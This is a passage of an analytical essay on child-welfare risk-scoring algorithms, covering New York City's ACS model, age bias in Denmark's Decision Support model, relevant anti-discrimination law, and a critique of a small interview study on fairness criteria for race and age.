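The check on histories is a version of individual fairness that measures similarity by past records, so it carries over any bias in who gets reported. The check on performance is too vague to assess, because similar performance could mean equal error rates or equal calibration.

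ACS also told state auditors that the model had identified risk better than experienced caseworkers, with fewer false positives and more equitable results by race. According to City & State (2023), the auditors found evidence that ACS takes steps to address bias, which they did not find at every agency they examined. But VICE reports that ACS could not produce logs of its bias tests or say how often it ran them. ACS's claim about the model may well be true, since the case for using a score over unaided judgment has held up reasonably well elsewhere, but outsiders have only the agency's own statement as evidence.

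ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. The digital-rights group EFF objects that this makes the extra scrutiny hard to challenge. When the state auditors asked whether the public could complain about the algorithm, ACS replied that "there would be no basis for a complaint", because the tool only sets priorities. That is a poor answer, because choosing which 3,000 families get a closer look is a decision about those families, even if a minor one.

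Abdurahman goes further and argues that work on fairness and transparency only manages the immediate problem, and that greater accuracy is not the remedy the people harmed by these systems want. Someone who thinks ACS should investigate far fewer families has good reason to consider the choice of inputs secondary. But that objection is to the investigations, and without the model the review unit would still have to choose its cases, perhaps by going back to the old checklist.

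*Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026), a conference study, gives the fullest account of how parents see the system. It draws on more than 1,200 pages of documents and repeated interviews with 12 Black parents. Washington concludes that zip code, use of services and case history act as proxies that build systemic racism into the model. Parents described "feeling" the model's judgments through caseworkers' behaviour and the services they had to accept. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025), an earlier essay from the same research, gives the number of parents as 13 and reports that only two of them knew about the algorithms.

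One of the parents, whom Washington calls Kassy, was a 25-year-old first-time mother in the Bronx. She told the police that her child's father had assaulted her, and an officer reported her to the child-abuse hotline. ACS investigated and did not confirm any maltreatment. The model has used kinds of information such as her age, her borough and the hotline report.

The interviews are good evidence of how an investigation feels and how little parents know about the scoring, but much weaker evidence of the model's effects, because parents who cannot see their scores cannot tell what the model changed from what would have happened anyway. Washington acknowledges that emerging research (Eiermann's study of 121 counties) suggests that algorithms have not increased disparities for Black children, but argues that claims of fairness help legitimise the state's power over these families.

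### Changes since May 2025

ACS retrained the model in 2025 on investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, using about 815,000 observations, nearly six times as many as before. This largely resolves the complaint about outdated data. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation describes the inputs only as records of past and current child-welfare involvement, so it is unclear whether the new version still uses the community district or the mother's age.

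ACS also gave the new version a less demanding test. It had tested the old model on investigations from the year after its training data, which is fairly close to real use, but it tested the new one on other cases from the same 11 years as its training data. The model now also ranks families on a milder track called CARES, although the city lists only closed investigations as training data. ACS reported six algorithmic tools for 2025, five of which make predictions about families or children.

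The city's written rules on algorithms have changed more than its practice. In November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that creates an office to audit agencies' algorithms and investigate public complaints, and requires citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation. The office must also list the AI systems it has assessed before deployment, but this may not help with a model that has been in use since 2018.

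The office was due by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). State auditors reported in August that the city still had no formal process for handling public concerns about AI. It also had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive.

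## Denmark: a score driven by the child's age

Outsiders cannot tell how much age counts in New York City's model, which had 279 inputs. A Danish model called Decision Support had only nine, and the child's age carried the most weight. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained the weights through a freedom of information request and audited the model in *Failing Our Youngest*. They found that it gave babies the lowest scores and concluded that it discriminates by age.

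### The pilot

Danish municipalities run child protection, and the law gives them 24 hours to make a first assessment of each referral. They received 138,088 referrals in 2019. A research team led by Michael Rosholm of Aarhus University built Decision Support, inspired by the Allegheny tool, to help with this assessment.

The team tried the model on 208 cases in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring between November 2018 and February 2019. Caseworkers rated a child's risk from 1 to 10, then saw the model's score on the same scale and could revise their rating. They did so in 21% of cases. One caseworker rated the risk at 4 for a 16-year-old referred for committing a crime, then raised it to 8 after seeing the model's score of 10. Nobody told the families that a model was scoring their cases.

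The target outcome was any of three events within six months of a referral: a placement outside the home, a new "severe" referral, or a preventive service. A referral was severe if it concerned physical or sexual abuse, a parent's substance abuse, or a crime by the child. Preventive services range from practical help for the family to a place in a youth club, and the auditors could not determine which ones the developers had counted. Caseworkers decide on placements and services, so a high score could lead them to choose one, which would then make the score appear correct.

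The developers fitted the model to about 120,000 referrals from 2014 and 2015. They began with about 300 variables and used LASSO, as in Allegheny County, to choose the nine in the model. Hansen and colleagues had no access to the training data, and the developers declined to share their code or test results. The auditors could still calculate the score of any hypothetical child, but they could not check how often the scores were right.

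### Working out a score by hand

The formula starts at 0.1175 and adds a contribution for each input:

weight × (child's value − average) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely an input varies among the referrals. The last two columns below follow from the published weights.

| Input | Weight | Average | Standard deviation | Contribution if zero | Each extra unit adds |
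|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age in years | 0.0541 | 9.6308 | 4.8251 | −0.1080 | 0.0112 |
| Referrals, past 90 days | 0.0122 | 0.4919 | 1.0474 | −0.0057 | 0.0116 |
| Referrals, past 180 days | 0.0472 | 0.7724 | 1.4455 | −0.0252 | 0.0327 |
| Referral for a crime by the child | 0.0068 | 0.0130 | 0.1131 | −0.0008 | 0.0601 |
| Referral for physical or sexual abuse | 0.0212 | 0.0208 | 0.1428 | −0.0031 | 0.1485 |
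| Referral for a parent's substance abuse | 0.0245 | 0.0616 | 0.2403 | −0.0063 | 0.1020 |
| Services, past 180 days | 0.0116 | 0.0306 | 0.1790 | −0.0020 | 0.0648 |
| Placements, past year | −0.0002 | 0.0251 | 0.1777 | 0.0000 | −0.0011 |
| Placements, past five years | 0.0094 | 0.0680 | 0.3364 | −0.0019 | 0.0279 |

If everything except age is zero, the other eight inputs together subtract 0.0450. A newborn with no recorded history therefore gets

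0.1175 − 0.1080 − 0.0450 ≈ −0.035.

For a 17-year-old, the age term is 0.0541 × (17 − 9.6308) / 4.8251 = 0.0826, so the total is

0.1175 + 0.0826 − 0.0450 ≈ 0.155.

The raw score is meant to estimate the chance of the target outcome. Because the formula only adds up terms, it can produce a plausible chance, such as 15.5%, or an impossible one, such as minus 3.5%. Caseworkers never saw the raw score. The developers ranked all the raw scores and divided them into ten equal bands. Band 1 ends at 0.009, band 6 runs from 0.110 to 0.131, band 8 from 0.145 to 0.186, and band 10 starts at 0.237. The newborn is in band 1 and the 17-year-old is in band 8, although they differ only in age.

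Now suppose someone refers the newborn because of a parent's substance abuse. Hansen and colleagues add 0.1020 for the type of referral, and also count it as one referral in the past 90 days and one in the past 180:

−0.0354 + 0.1020 + 0.0116 + 0.0327 ≈ 0.111.

That just reaches band 6. But the auditors list these two counts as *prior* referrals. Every record in the training data is a referral, so counts that included the current one would all be at least 1, but they average 0.49 and 0.77. Without the double counting, the newborn gets 0.067, which is band 4. The auditors therefore seem to have understated the problem they found.

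| Child's first referral | Band if it counts as a past referral | Band if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn, parent's substance abuse | 6 | 4 |
| One-year-old, physical or sexual abuse | 8 | 6 |
| Two-year-old, suspected neglect | 2 | 1 |
| 12-year-old, skipping school | 7 | 5 |
| 17-year-old, skipping school | 9 | 8 |

On the more likely reading, a 17-year-old whose school reports truancy for the first time scores higher than a one-year-old reported as abused. A report of abuse adds about as much to the score as 13 years of age.

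The pilot included a real case much like the third row, a two-year-old referred on suspicion of neglect. The caseworker rated the risk 9, the model gave a 1, and the caseworker kept the 9. Nothing more is known about the child, so the caseworker may have been wrong. But the formula has no input for neglect, and the child evidently had no recent history, so the model's score came from age alone.

### Why age had so much weight

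The auditors suggest that older children score higher because people report them more often. In Danish figures for 2015 to 2020, the number of referrals rises with age (a rank correlation of 0.7), and so does the number of children in placements (0.97). Small children may lack the words to tell anyone what is happening to them. Ratner and Schrøder, in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, add that schools send more referrals than day-care centres. In 2018, schools sent 22.5% of referrals and day care sent 5.9%, according to Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*. The difference is partly because children spend more years in school.

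The auditors also attribute the model's reliance on age to its training data, which left out children whom nobody had ever referred. In a 2023 policy brief published by the Crown Princess Mary Center, two of the auditors and a colleague compare this to teaching a computer to recognise bad apples without showing it any good ones. The auditors think that including children who were never referred would have made age less likely to be the model's most informative input.

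Both suggestions need some care, because a score fitted only to referrals models what happens after a referral, not how often people refer each age group. Suppose a group of 1,000 toddlers and a group of 1,000 teenagers contain equal numbers of children in danger.

| | Toddlers | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| In danger | 100 | 100 |
| Referred | 100 | 200 |
| Referred and in danger | 30 | 60 |
| Later placed or given services | 10 | 40 |

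The model would predict a 10% chance of the outcome for a referred toddler and a 20% chance for a referred teenager. The gap comes entirely from the last row. If staff had acted in half of the dangerous cases in each group, both predictions would be 15%, even though people refer twice as many teenagers.

Adding the children nobody referred, and labelling them all safe, would lower the predictions to 1% for toddlers and 4% for teenagers. The gap in percentage points would shrink, and past referrals would matter much more relative to age. But teenagers would be four times as likely as toddlers to have the outcome, rather than twice, and 70 endangered toddlers would count as safe in the data. If small children's maltreatment often goes unnoticed, this remedy would make the score understate their risk.

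The choice of outcome is a more convincing explanation. One of the three events partly records crimes by children, which babies do not commit, and youth clubs are also for older children. Teachers also see schoolchildren every day and can refer them again. The shape of the formula probably made matters worse for newborns. Rosholm and colleagues report that most Danish removals happen in the teenage years or shortly after birth, but the pilot formula could only fit a straight line across ages, so it may have scored newborns too low even as a prediction of what caseworkers would do.

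None of this is evidence that older children are in more danger. The placement figures count everyone living in care on 31 December. A child placed at two and still in care at 12 appears among the 12-year-olds, so the numbers would rise with age even if removal were equally likely at every age. Hansen and colleagues found no evidence in the research literature that being older raises the risk. That does not prove the risk is equal, but a model should not rank teenagers so far above babies without evidence that they are at greater risk. In the United States, younger children have higher rates of confirmed maltreatment and especially of death from it.

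### Need and notice

The auditors' main charge is that the model scores otherwise identical cases differently because of the child's age. If that were enough to make a score discriminatory, a rule to visit babies first would be discriminatory too. Hansen and colleagues do not really oppose all differences by age. They object that the model rates a parent's substance abuse as less risky for a one-year-old, who depends on that parent completely, than for a 17-year-old, who can partly cope alone. Their objection implies that the baby should get the higher score.

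So the objection has to be about why children of different ages are treated differently. The difference reflects need if age would still be linked to harm even if adults could see every child equally well. A baby left with a drunk parent cannot leave, phone anyone or find food, whoever is watching. It also seemed obvious to people Cheng and colleagues interviewed that younger children are more vulnerable. But if the link depends on who sees the child, whether the child can talk, and how long a file has had to grow, the difference reflects how readily harm is noticed. The pilot formula counts an empty file as a sign of lower risk at any age, but an empty file means much less for a newborn, who has had no time to build up a record.

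Teenagers' higher scores may also partly reflect need. A 16-year-old in trouble with the police may well need a residential school or a personal counsellor, and the model may predict correctly that the municipality will provide one. But the assessment within 24 hours is mainly about immediate danger. Caseworkers in the pilot said they first ask whether the child is safe now, and then what will happen in the long run if nobody helps the family. These questions involve different risk factors, and caseworkers cannot answer both with one score.

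The charge of age discrimination against the pilot model is therefore justified, though for a narrower reason than the auditors give. The model's age term reflects what officials had done and recorded, and nobody has shown that it reflects how much danger children are in. A better test would compare age groups on harm that does not depend on a caseworker's decision. Rosholm and colleagues did something like this with their later model and found that children with high scores had more fractures, mental illness, criminal charges and school absence. But they could measure charges only from age 15 and school absence only from age six, so neither of these two checks covers toddlers.

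### The developers' answer and the later model

The age problem became public in February 2021, when the Danish magazine Zetland reported on tests by Therese Moreau, a student who later became the audit's first author. *Citizens’ data afterlives* (Ratner and Thylstrup, 2024) reports that the developers accepted there might be a problem and said they had checked for bias by sex and ethnicity but had not thought about age.

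Their remedy was to set the ten bands separately for each year of age, so that the top band would contain the highest-scoring 10% of newborns, the highest-scoring 10% of one-year-olds, and so on. This statistical parity by age stops teenagers from crowding babies out of the top bands. But it also worsens calibration, and if referred newborns are in more danger than referred nine-year-olds, too few newborns will get a high score.

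This remedy would not have helped the two-year-old in the pilot either. A first referral for neglect gives a two-year-old almost the lowest possible raw score for that age, so the child would still have ranked at the bottom among two-year-olds. The formula also needed an input for neglect.

The later model has far more inputs. Rosholm and colleagues fitted it to referrals from 2016 and 2017, and narrowed the target outcome to removal within four months, which followed 3.6% of referrals. They write that Danish law would require such a tool to leave out sex and ethnicity, and they left both out. They kept age, which was the most influential input. The model can assign high risk to both newborns and teenagers because it uses decision trees rather than a straight line. Its AUC was 0.86 with the information available to caseworkers. The developers acknowledge that the age pattern of removals could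 bias the scores, and report that their conclusions hold when they neutralise age.

One of their results suggests that a score may not need the child's age. A simpler model with seven inputs, none of them age, reached an AUC of 0.82, about two points below the same kind of model with many more inputs. It is unclear how much the best model would lose without age. Leaving age out would not make a score neutral, because six of the seven inputs concern earlier referrals, services or removals. A newborn has had little time to accumulate these, so they act as proxies for age.

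No Danish municipality uses the model, and its developers had not tried it on real cases when they published it in July 2024. A legal scholar had argued in 2021 that testing it on real families would be unlawful, because the law requires caseworkers to consider in each case what information they need. The state's attorney disagreed, and confirmed that view in March 2022. But Ratner and Schrøder report that the project's leaders no longer wanted to proceed while any doubt remained, and decided to use only invented cases in workshops. The legal doubts were about data, not the age bias that had damaged the project's reputation.

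Those doubts may soon matter less, because in September 2026 the Danish government published a draft law on public bodies' use of AI with personal data, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026). According to Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026), it would give authorities a general legal basis for developing and using such systems. In the same article, a security consultant warns that the draft invites unlawful practice. It had not become law by late October, when Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) reported that it could bring AI recommendations into municipal casework and that the social workers' union was uneasy. Even with a general legal basis for using the data, it would remain an open question whether a particular use of age is fair.

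### What the law allows

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include age, but the EU's Court of Justice accepts a difference in treatment that has an objective reason and is proportionate to it. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, and child protection is largely a national matter. However, EU law governs the processing of personal data, so the Charter probably applies to a score calculated from personal records. Article 24 gives children a right to the protection they need, which supports giving more attention to the ages at greatest risk.

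Denmark's statutory ban on age discrimination covers only the labour market. Its laws against discrimination by sex and ethnic origin apply more broadly, which may be why the developers believed they had to exclude those two attributes but could keep age. A general principle of administrative law still requires municipalities to treat like cases alike and to have relevant, objective reasons for any difference. The European Convention on Human Rights, which is part of Danish law, also requires a reasonable justification for treating families differently because of age.

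A municipality could easily justify giving priority to babies because they are fragile. It would have much more trouble defending the pilot formula, because caseworkers' past habit of providing more services to teenagers is a poor reason to put a truant ahead of an abused infant. The score can influence the decision even though, as the usual reply goes, the caseworker makes it. The caseworker who moved from 4 to 8 did not ignore the score, although the one in the neglect case did.

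In the United States, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in federally funded programmes, as Title VI does for race. It protects people of every age, unlike the better-known employment law, which covers only people aged 40 and over. But it has broad exceptions. It does not apply to age limits that a legislature has written into a law on who may receive a benefit, so an agency for children can turn adults away. It also allows a programme to use reasonable factors other than age, even if they affect age groups differently, and to consider age itself where this is necessary for its normal operation or for a goal set by statute.

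HHS regulations explain when age is necessary in this sense. An agency may use age to measure another characteristic if it meets all of these conditions:

- The agency needs to measure that characteristic to run the programme or achieve its statutory goal.
- Age is a reasonable measure of it.
- Measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

Using age as a measure of a child's fragility is fairly easy to justify under the regulations. An agency has to know how badly a child could be hurt, age is a good guide to that, and a screener cannot examine a child over the phone. The regulations also presume that age distinctions are necessary in programmes that provide special benefits to children. Whether that presumption covers a risk score depends on whether an investigation is a benefit, on which Allegheny County and its critics disagree.

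A formula like the Danish one would probably fail to meet the conditions. An agency has no need to measure how likely officials are to notice a child, if that is mainly what age measures. If age is supposed to measure danger, nobody has shown that it does so reasonably. Courts may be more lenient about age than about race, but the agency would still have to show that the formula met the conditions, and showing that it predicts the agency's own past decisions well would not be enough.

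Using a mother's age as a proxy for her experience or support is harder to justify, because the agency has to show that it cannot practicably measure them directly. That may be true at the hotline, where a screener has only a phone call and a file. It is much less plausible ten days into an investigation, when a caseworker has met the mother and can ask who helps with the baby.

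## Twelve people on general rules for race and age

Allegheny County, New York City and the Danish developers left race or ethnicity out of their scores but kept age, and said little about why the two should be treated differently. In a 2021 interview study, Cheng and colleagues put that question to people outside these agencies. The study is too small for its headline percentages to mean much. The reasons people gave are more useful, because any agency that treats race and age differently will need similar reasons.

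### The participants and the sessions

Cheng and colleagues wanted to interview parents and social workers who had investigated child abuse. To find the social workers, they wrote to the social-work departments of four public universities, which forwarded the invitation to their students. Eight students aged 18 to 34 took part, and five had experience as social workers. The researchers found the four parents through parent groups and their own social-media accounts. Three had only teenage or adult children, and the fourth, the only man in the study, had two young children. One of the 12 participants, a student, was Black.

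Each session took about 90 minutes over video, and participants received a $30 gift card. They shared their screens and thought aloud while using software that displayed cases and predictions. The cases were synthetic, modelled on real records from Allegheny County. The researchers reduced the county's score to two labels, high-risk and low-risk. To avoid overwhelming participants, they showed only some of the more than 100 attributes the county uses.

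The researchers asked about five attributes: the child's age and gender, the family's race, its use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender. For each one, they asked whether a fair algorithm should meet three criteria:

- Unawareness: the algorithm should not consider the attribute.
- Statistical parity: it should label the same share of each group high-risk.
- Equalized odds: it should be "equally accurate at identifying low- and high-risk cases" in each group.

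That makes 15 questions per person, or 180 answers if everybody answered everything.

Participants also saw pictures of the second and third criteria. The published versions compare infants with adolescents, and each has one panel that breaks the rule and one that satisfies it. For statistical parity, the panel that breaks the rule shows 75% of infants and 50% of adolescents labelled high-risk, and the other shows 50% of each. For equalized odds, both panels show a third of the low-risk children in each group wrongly labelled high-risk. The panel that breaks the rule shows a third of the high-risk infants and half of the high-risk adolescents wrongly labelled low-risk, and the other shows half of each.

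In both pictures, the fair panel flags fewer infants or misses more infants in danger. If participants saw the same numbers, the pictures may have made some of them less favorable to equal treatment by age. The order of the questions may also have affected their answers, because participants were comparing pairs of families at this stage too. One student rejected statistical parity by age because she had just given priority to the younger children in the pairs.

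### Race against age

The table shows how many of the 12 people supported each criterion. The last column gives the minimum number of people who answered differently for race and age.

| | Race | Age | Fewest who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Statistical parity | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Equalized odds | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Six of the twelve participants wanted a score to ignore race, but only two wanted it to ignore age. Fewer also supported statistical parity for age than for race. Everyone treated race and age the same on equalized odds, which eight people supported for all five attributes and four rejected for all five.

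Cheng and colleagues pool the results for the five attributes, which gives 66.7% support for equalized odds, 43.3% for statistical parity and 41.7% for unawareness. Pooling hides the difference between race and age. Without the answers about age, unawareness and statistical parity would each have had about half of people's support. The percentages also make the study look larger than it is, since the 40 answers in favour of equalized odds come from eight people who each said yes for all five attributes. One of the counts may also be off by one, because the paper's text says six people supported unawareness for each attribute except age, which would make 43.3% rather than 41.7%.

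The researchers saw no difference between the students' and parents' answers, but with only four parents they could easily have missed a large difference.

### Reasons for treating age differently

Several participants thought age mattered because of language. One student said that a younger child "that doesn't have language" is definitely at higher risk than a child who can talk.

Few children of any age seem to contact an agency themselves. According to the Children's Bureau, professionals made 70.9% of the reports that American agencies screened in during 2023. Police and other legal staff made 21.4%, school staff 21.1% and medical staff 11.2%. Parents, other relatives, friends and neighbours made 14.4%. All other identified non-professionals, who presumably include children reporting their own abuse, made about 0.4%. But if an older child tells a teacher, who then contacts the agency,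 the agency records the report as coming from the teacher. The figures don't refute the argument, but they suggest that being able to talk helps children mainly when they have an adult to tell.

A child's ability to talk matters most when a screener makes a mistake. If the screener wrongly closes a referral about a ten-year-old, the child may tell somebody else a month later, but a baby can't, so the danger may last longer. This is a good reason to take more care over referrals about young children, even if they are no more likely than older ones to be in danger. It isn't evidence that they are more likely to be, and a score trained on official records may rate them as less likely, as the Danish one did. Age is also only a rough guide to whether a child can talk. A 15-year-old with a severe disability may be unable to, and a screener could ask the caller about that directly.

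Another student, who had casework experience, pointed out that children under five are not yet at school, so "there may be fewer adult eyes on the child". There is good evidence for this in *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic* (Benson, Fitzpatrick and Bondurant, 2025), which studied 14 years of maltreatment reports from across the United States and found that educators report cases that would otherwise go unreported. Two methods led to this result. One used the cut-off dates for starting school, since a child born just before the cut-off can begin a year earlier than a child born just after it, though the two are otherwise much alike. The other used the dates of the school calendar.

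The student argued against statistical parity on the grounds that older children might have higher referral rates without suffering more abuse. That possibility is a better argument for parity, because a score that relies on past referrals may then rank older children too high. Requiring equal flag rates would limit this error, and the Danish developers proposed the same remedy.

Other participants rejected statistical parity because they expected base rates to differ by age. A mother of three thought there would be more high-risk predictions for younger children, so the age groups "shouldn't be looked at the same". The national figures are consistent with her view, at least for confirmed maltreatment. But recorded base rates also differ by race, and have every year since at least 2008, according to the federal table *FAM7.A Child maltreatment*. Anyone who rejects statistical parity for age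 because base rates differ therefore needs a further reason to support it for race.

The further reason could be that the age gap reflects real danger, while the racial gap partly reflects who gets reported and how officials decide. This is a reasonable empirical claim, but the evidence on race is mixed. Reporting does vary widely. In 2023, Vermont received about 171 referrals per 1,000 children and Hawaii about 20, according to the Children's Bureau. Recorded rates by age also depend on reporting, but the case for a real difference by age is stronger because babies are physically fragile and the gap in deaths is so large.

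One student took the idea of base rates further and wanted high-risk predictions to match the demographic data on victims as closely as possible. She recognised that some groups might be under-reported or over-represented, but still thought the data were the best available guide. Her rule would build the recorded racial gap into the score, which Cheng and colleagues warn could reinforce historical injustice.

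One of the two people who wanted age ignored, a student with casework experience, thought the type of alleged abuse should set a case's priority. The student also said a score should use any factor that research links to the outcome. These views are consistent only if age doesn't improve the predictions once the score includes the type of allegation. Age apparently does improve them in Allegheny County, because the second version of the tool used both. By the student's principle, then, the score should probably use age. That principle would also allow race whenever race improves the predictions, so it cannot by itself justify treating race and age differently.

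### Reasons for and against using race

A mother with one grown-up child thought that using race would open up "room for systemic racism" and bring in unconscious biases. Her worry is reasonable, because a formula can learn from the decisions of people who have such biases. But leaving race out closed only about a quarter of the racial gap in Allegheny County's "mandatory" labels, much less than supporters of omitting it might expect.

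Other participants thought that ignoring race could keep discrimination in place, and that a score should take race into account to correct it. Ignoring race does leave the proxies untouched, but giving a model information about race does not by itself correct anything. In Allegheny County, using race as an ordinary input widened the racial gap. To reduce a racial gap, somebody has to decide which differences are errors and then change the score, as Oregon did with separate thresholds.

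A score can use race in at least two ways, as a predictor or as a correction, and these can push scores in opposite directions. The question about unawareness did not distinguish between them, so a person who answered no might have wanted either. Someone who wanted race as a predictor would disagree with someone who wanted it as a correction about almost any actual score. A developer therefore can't learn what to build from the answers of those who did not support unawareness for race.

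The mother who feared systemic racism also suggested, as a compromise, recording race "only to report certain disparities". This is the best supported of the participants' ideas about race. It is compatible with unawareness, which concerns only the inputs to the score, and it gives auditors the data they need, as in Allegheny County. But an audit does not by itself reduce a disparity, and an agency that finds a disparity still has to decide whether it is unfair and what to do about it.

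Nobody in the published account seems to have suggested recording age only for audits, though the Danish model showed that audits by age would be useful too.

### Why equalized odds drew the same answers for both

Supporters of equalized odds mostly wanted the score to be accurate for everybody. One student said the goal was 100% accuracy, but would put equal accuracy across groups first if forced to choose.

 

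Equalized odds is also compatible with the view that young children are in danger more often. If two age groups have different base rates, a score with equal error rates will flag a larger share of the higher-risk group. A person can therefore want the score to use age, expect it to flag more young children, and still want equal error rates across age groups. Taken together, the results in the age column of the table fit this view.

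The wording probably helped as well, because few people would object to a score that is "equally accurate". The question did not mention that equalizing accuracy might mean lowering it for some group. When the interviewers raised this, participants disagreed. The student who had talked about "adult eyes" opposed lowering accuracy for any group and so rejected equalized odds. Another student also opposed lowering accuracy but supported equalized odds for every attribute. The mother who wanted race recorded for audits was willing to lower one group's accuracy to match another's.

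Equal accuracy usually requires accepting more of one kind of mistake to get fewer of another, as it did in Oregon. Someone who supports "equal accuracy" when asked a general question may or may not accept that trade.

Some participants preferred unequal accuracy in certain cases. One student wanted the score to be more accurate for larger groups and for those at greatest risk, to help as many children as possible. Another wanted it to be more accurate for children who are not white, because they are more at risk. Both had also said they wanted equal accuracy. They may have seen equality as the ideal and these priorities as a fallback, but the two conflict if both are treated as fixed rules.

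Similar reasoning counts against equalized odds by age. If missing a baby in danger is worse than missing a teenager in danger, an agency should accept more needless investigations of families with babies to miss fewer babies in danger. Error rates would then deliberately differ by age, which equalized odds does not allow. Anyone who wants to prioritize young children because they are fragile therefore has a reason to reject equalized odds for age, yet support for it was no lower for age than for race.

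The student who mentioned "adult eyes" also objected that equalizing the errors hides where the score performs badly. She wanted to know where it was less accurate so that people could find out why. An agency can equalize the errors and still show this by publishing the original error rates alongside the corrected ones, as Oregon did. Publishing only the corrected rates would hide the differences she wanted people to investigate.

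### Consistent answers and an exception for age

Cheng and colleagues report that participants' beliefs were consistent across attributes. On average, a person gave the same answer to a fairness question for about 4.4 of the five attributes (87.8%). This seems to conflict with the drop in support for unawareness, from six people for race to two for age.

The conflict disappears once we work out what the percentage would be if age were an exception for everyone. Suppose a participant wants a score to ignore every attribute except age. Four of her five answers match, so she is 80% consistent on unawareness. Now suppose that all 12 people made an exception for age on both unawareness and statistical parity, and never varied on equalized odds. The average would be

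(80% + 80% + 100%) / 3 = 86.7%.

That is only about one point below the actual figure, so a consistency of 87.8% is not evidence that people treated age like the other attributes.

The percentage also has a high minimum of 60%, because at least three of five yes-or-no answers must match. A person who tossed a coin for each answer would average 69%. Everybody was perfectly consistent on equalized odds, which raises the overall figure too. The other two criteria must have averaged about 82%.

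People can also apply one principle consistently and reach different answers for different attributes. Someone who thinks a score should use an attribute only if it reflects real danger may want the score to use age and ignore race. The researchers found that many participants gave the same reason across attributes. The student who rejected equalized odds, for example, said she felt "similarly regardless of the identity".

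### What "yes" and "no" meant

Cheng and colleagues found from participants' explanations that people had understood the questions about statistical parity and equalized odds in three ways. The possible meanings for statistical parity were as follows.

| How a person understood the question | Meaning of "yes" | Meaning of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Would equal rates be enough to make the score fair? | Equal rates are enough | Equal rates may still be unfair |
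| Must a fair score have equal rates? | Unequal rates are unfair | Unequal rates may be fair |
| Should developers make the rates equal? | They should adjust the score | They should not force it |

The first is a sufficient condition and the second is a necessary one. The third is about what developers should do, and a person could welcome equal rates but still object to forcing them.

One student said yes to statistical parity and the father of two said no to it for every attribute, so the study counts them on opposite sides, but they seem to agree. The student wanted to see similar numbers but said it was "also okay" if they weren't quite the same. The father also thought similar rates would be ideal, but said a fair algorithm did not have to achieve them.

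A mother of two said no to statistical parity for race because she thought balancing the rates so that the algorithm "appears to be fair" would manipulate the situation. The student who mentioned "adult eyes" worried that the algorithm would focus on "meeting a number". These two and the father are half of the six people who did not support statistical parity for race. If all three had understood the question as the first student did, nine of the 12 people might have supported it. Support for equalized odds might have risen from eight to ten, because the father and the "adult eyes" student also rejected it as a mandate.

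The different readings also help explain why some people supported both statistical parity and equalized odds, which no useful score can satisfy together when base rates differ. The father and that student rejected both rules. Among the other ten people, eight supported equalized odds for race and six supported statistical parity, so at least four must have supported both. They were asking for something impossible if they thought both rules were necessary, but they did not contradict themselves if they thought either rule would be sufficient.

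The comparison between race and age is probably less affected than the totals for each criterion, which are much harder to interpret. A person who understood the question one way for race most likely understood it the same way for age a few minutes later, so a change of answer probably reflects a real difference in how that person saw the two attributes.

### How much 12 people can show

Suppose exactly four people wanted a score to ignore race but not age, and nobody wanted the reverse. An exact sign test asks how often such a one-sided result would occur if each person who changed was equally likely to change in either direction. The probability that all four would go the same way is

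p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided one time in eight (p = 0.125), which is above the usual 0.05 threshold and is the lowest p these totals allow. If five people had changed in one direction and one in the other, the totals would be the same but p would be about 0.22. For statistical parity, where the totals differ by three, the lowest possible p is 0.25. Even if every change were in the same direction, at least six people would have had to change for p to fall below 0.05.

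Still, the difference between race and age is probably real, mainly because participants explained why they saw age differently. But the study can't show how common that view is. Even if the 12 people had been a random sample, six out of 12 would be consistent with support from about 21% to 79% of the population, and eight out of 12 with about 35% to 90%. The apparent preference for equalized odds over statistical parity for race rests on a difference of two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

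Twelve interviews are better suited to finding out what reasons people have. If a fifth of the population holds a view, the chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen people holds it is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. For a view held by one person in 20, the chance is 46%. But these participants were not a random sample. Most were young social-work students, and the researchers did not specifically look for parents whom an agency had investigated. A concern common among those parents could be missing from the study.

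## The same twelve people on pairs of families

In the same interviews, Cheng and colleagues asked the 12 participants to compare pairs of cases. More people wanted equal treatment in these comparisons than when they were asked about general rules. Six wanted a score to ignore race, but at least 10 wanted two families that differed only in race to get the same label. Two wanted a score to ignore the child's age, but five wanted the same label for two children who differed only in age.

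### The 14 pairs

Everyone judged the same 14 pairs of invented cases before seeing any predictions. A card for each case listed facts about the child, the family and the allegation. Participants could say that both cases should get the same label, whether high-risk or low-risk, or that only one should be high-risk, which the researchers called "prioritizing" that case. They could also say they had no opinion or were not comfortable answering.

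| Pair | What differed | How the 12 people answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child's age | 6 younger child first, 5 same label |
| 2 | Child's gender | At least 10 same label |
| 3 | Family's race | At least 10 same label |
| 4 | Public assistance | A majority agreed |
| 5 | Alleged perpetrator's gender | At least 10 same label |
| 6 | Type of allegation, perpetrator's age | 12 more serious allegation first |
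| 7 | Family's race, past referrals | 11 more past referrals first |
| 8 | Public assistance, child's age, who made the report | A majority agreed |
| 9 | Child's age, perpetrator's age (perpetrator not related to the child) | A majority agreed |
| 10 | Child's age, perpetrator's age (perpetrator related to the child) | A majority agreed |
| 11 | Number of parents, area's wealth, perpetrator's relationship to the child | 6 single parent, poorer area and non-parent perpetrator first, 5 same label |
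| 12 | Area's wealth, public assistance, past referrals | A majority agreed |
| 13 | Family's race, area's wealth, public assistance | A majority agreed |
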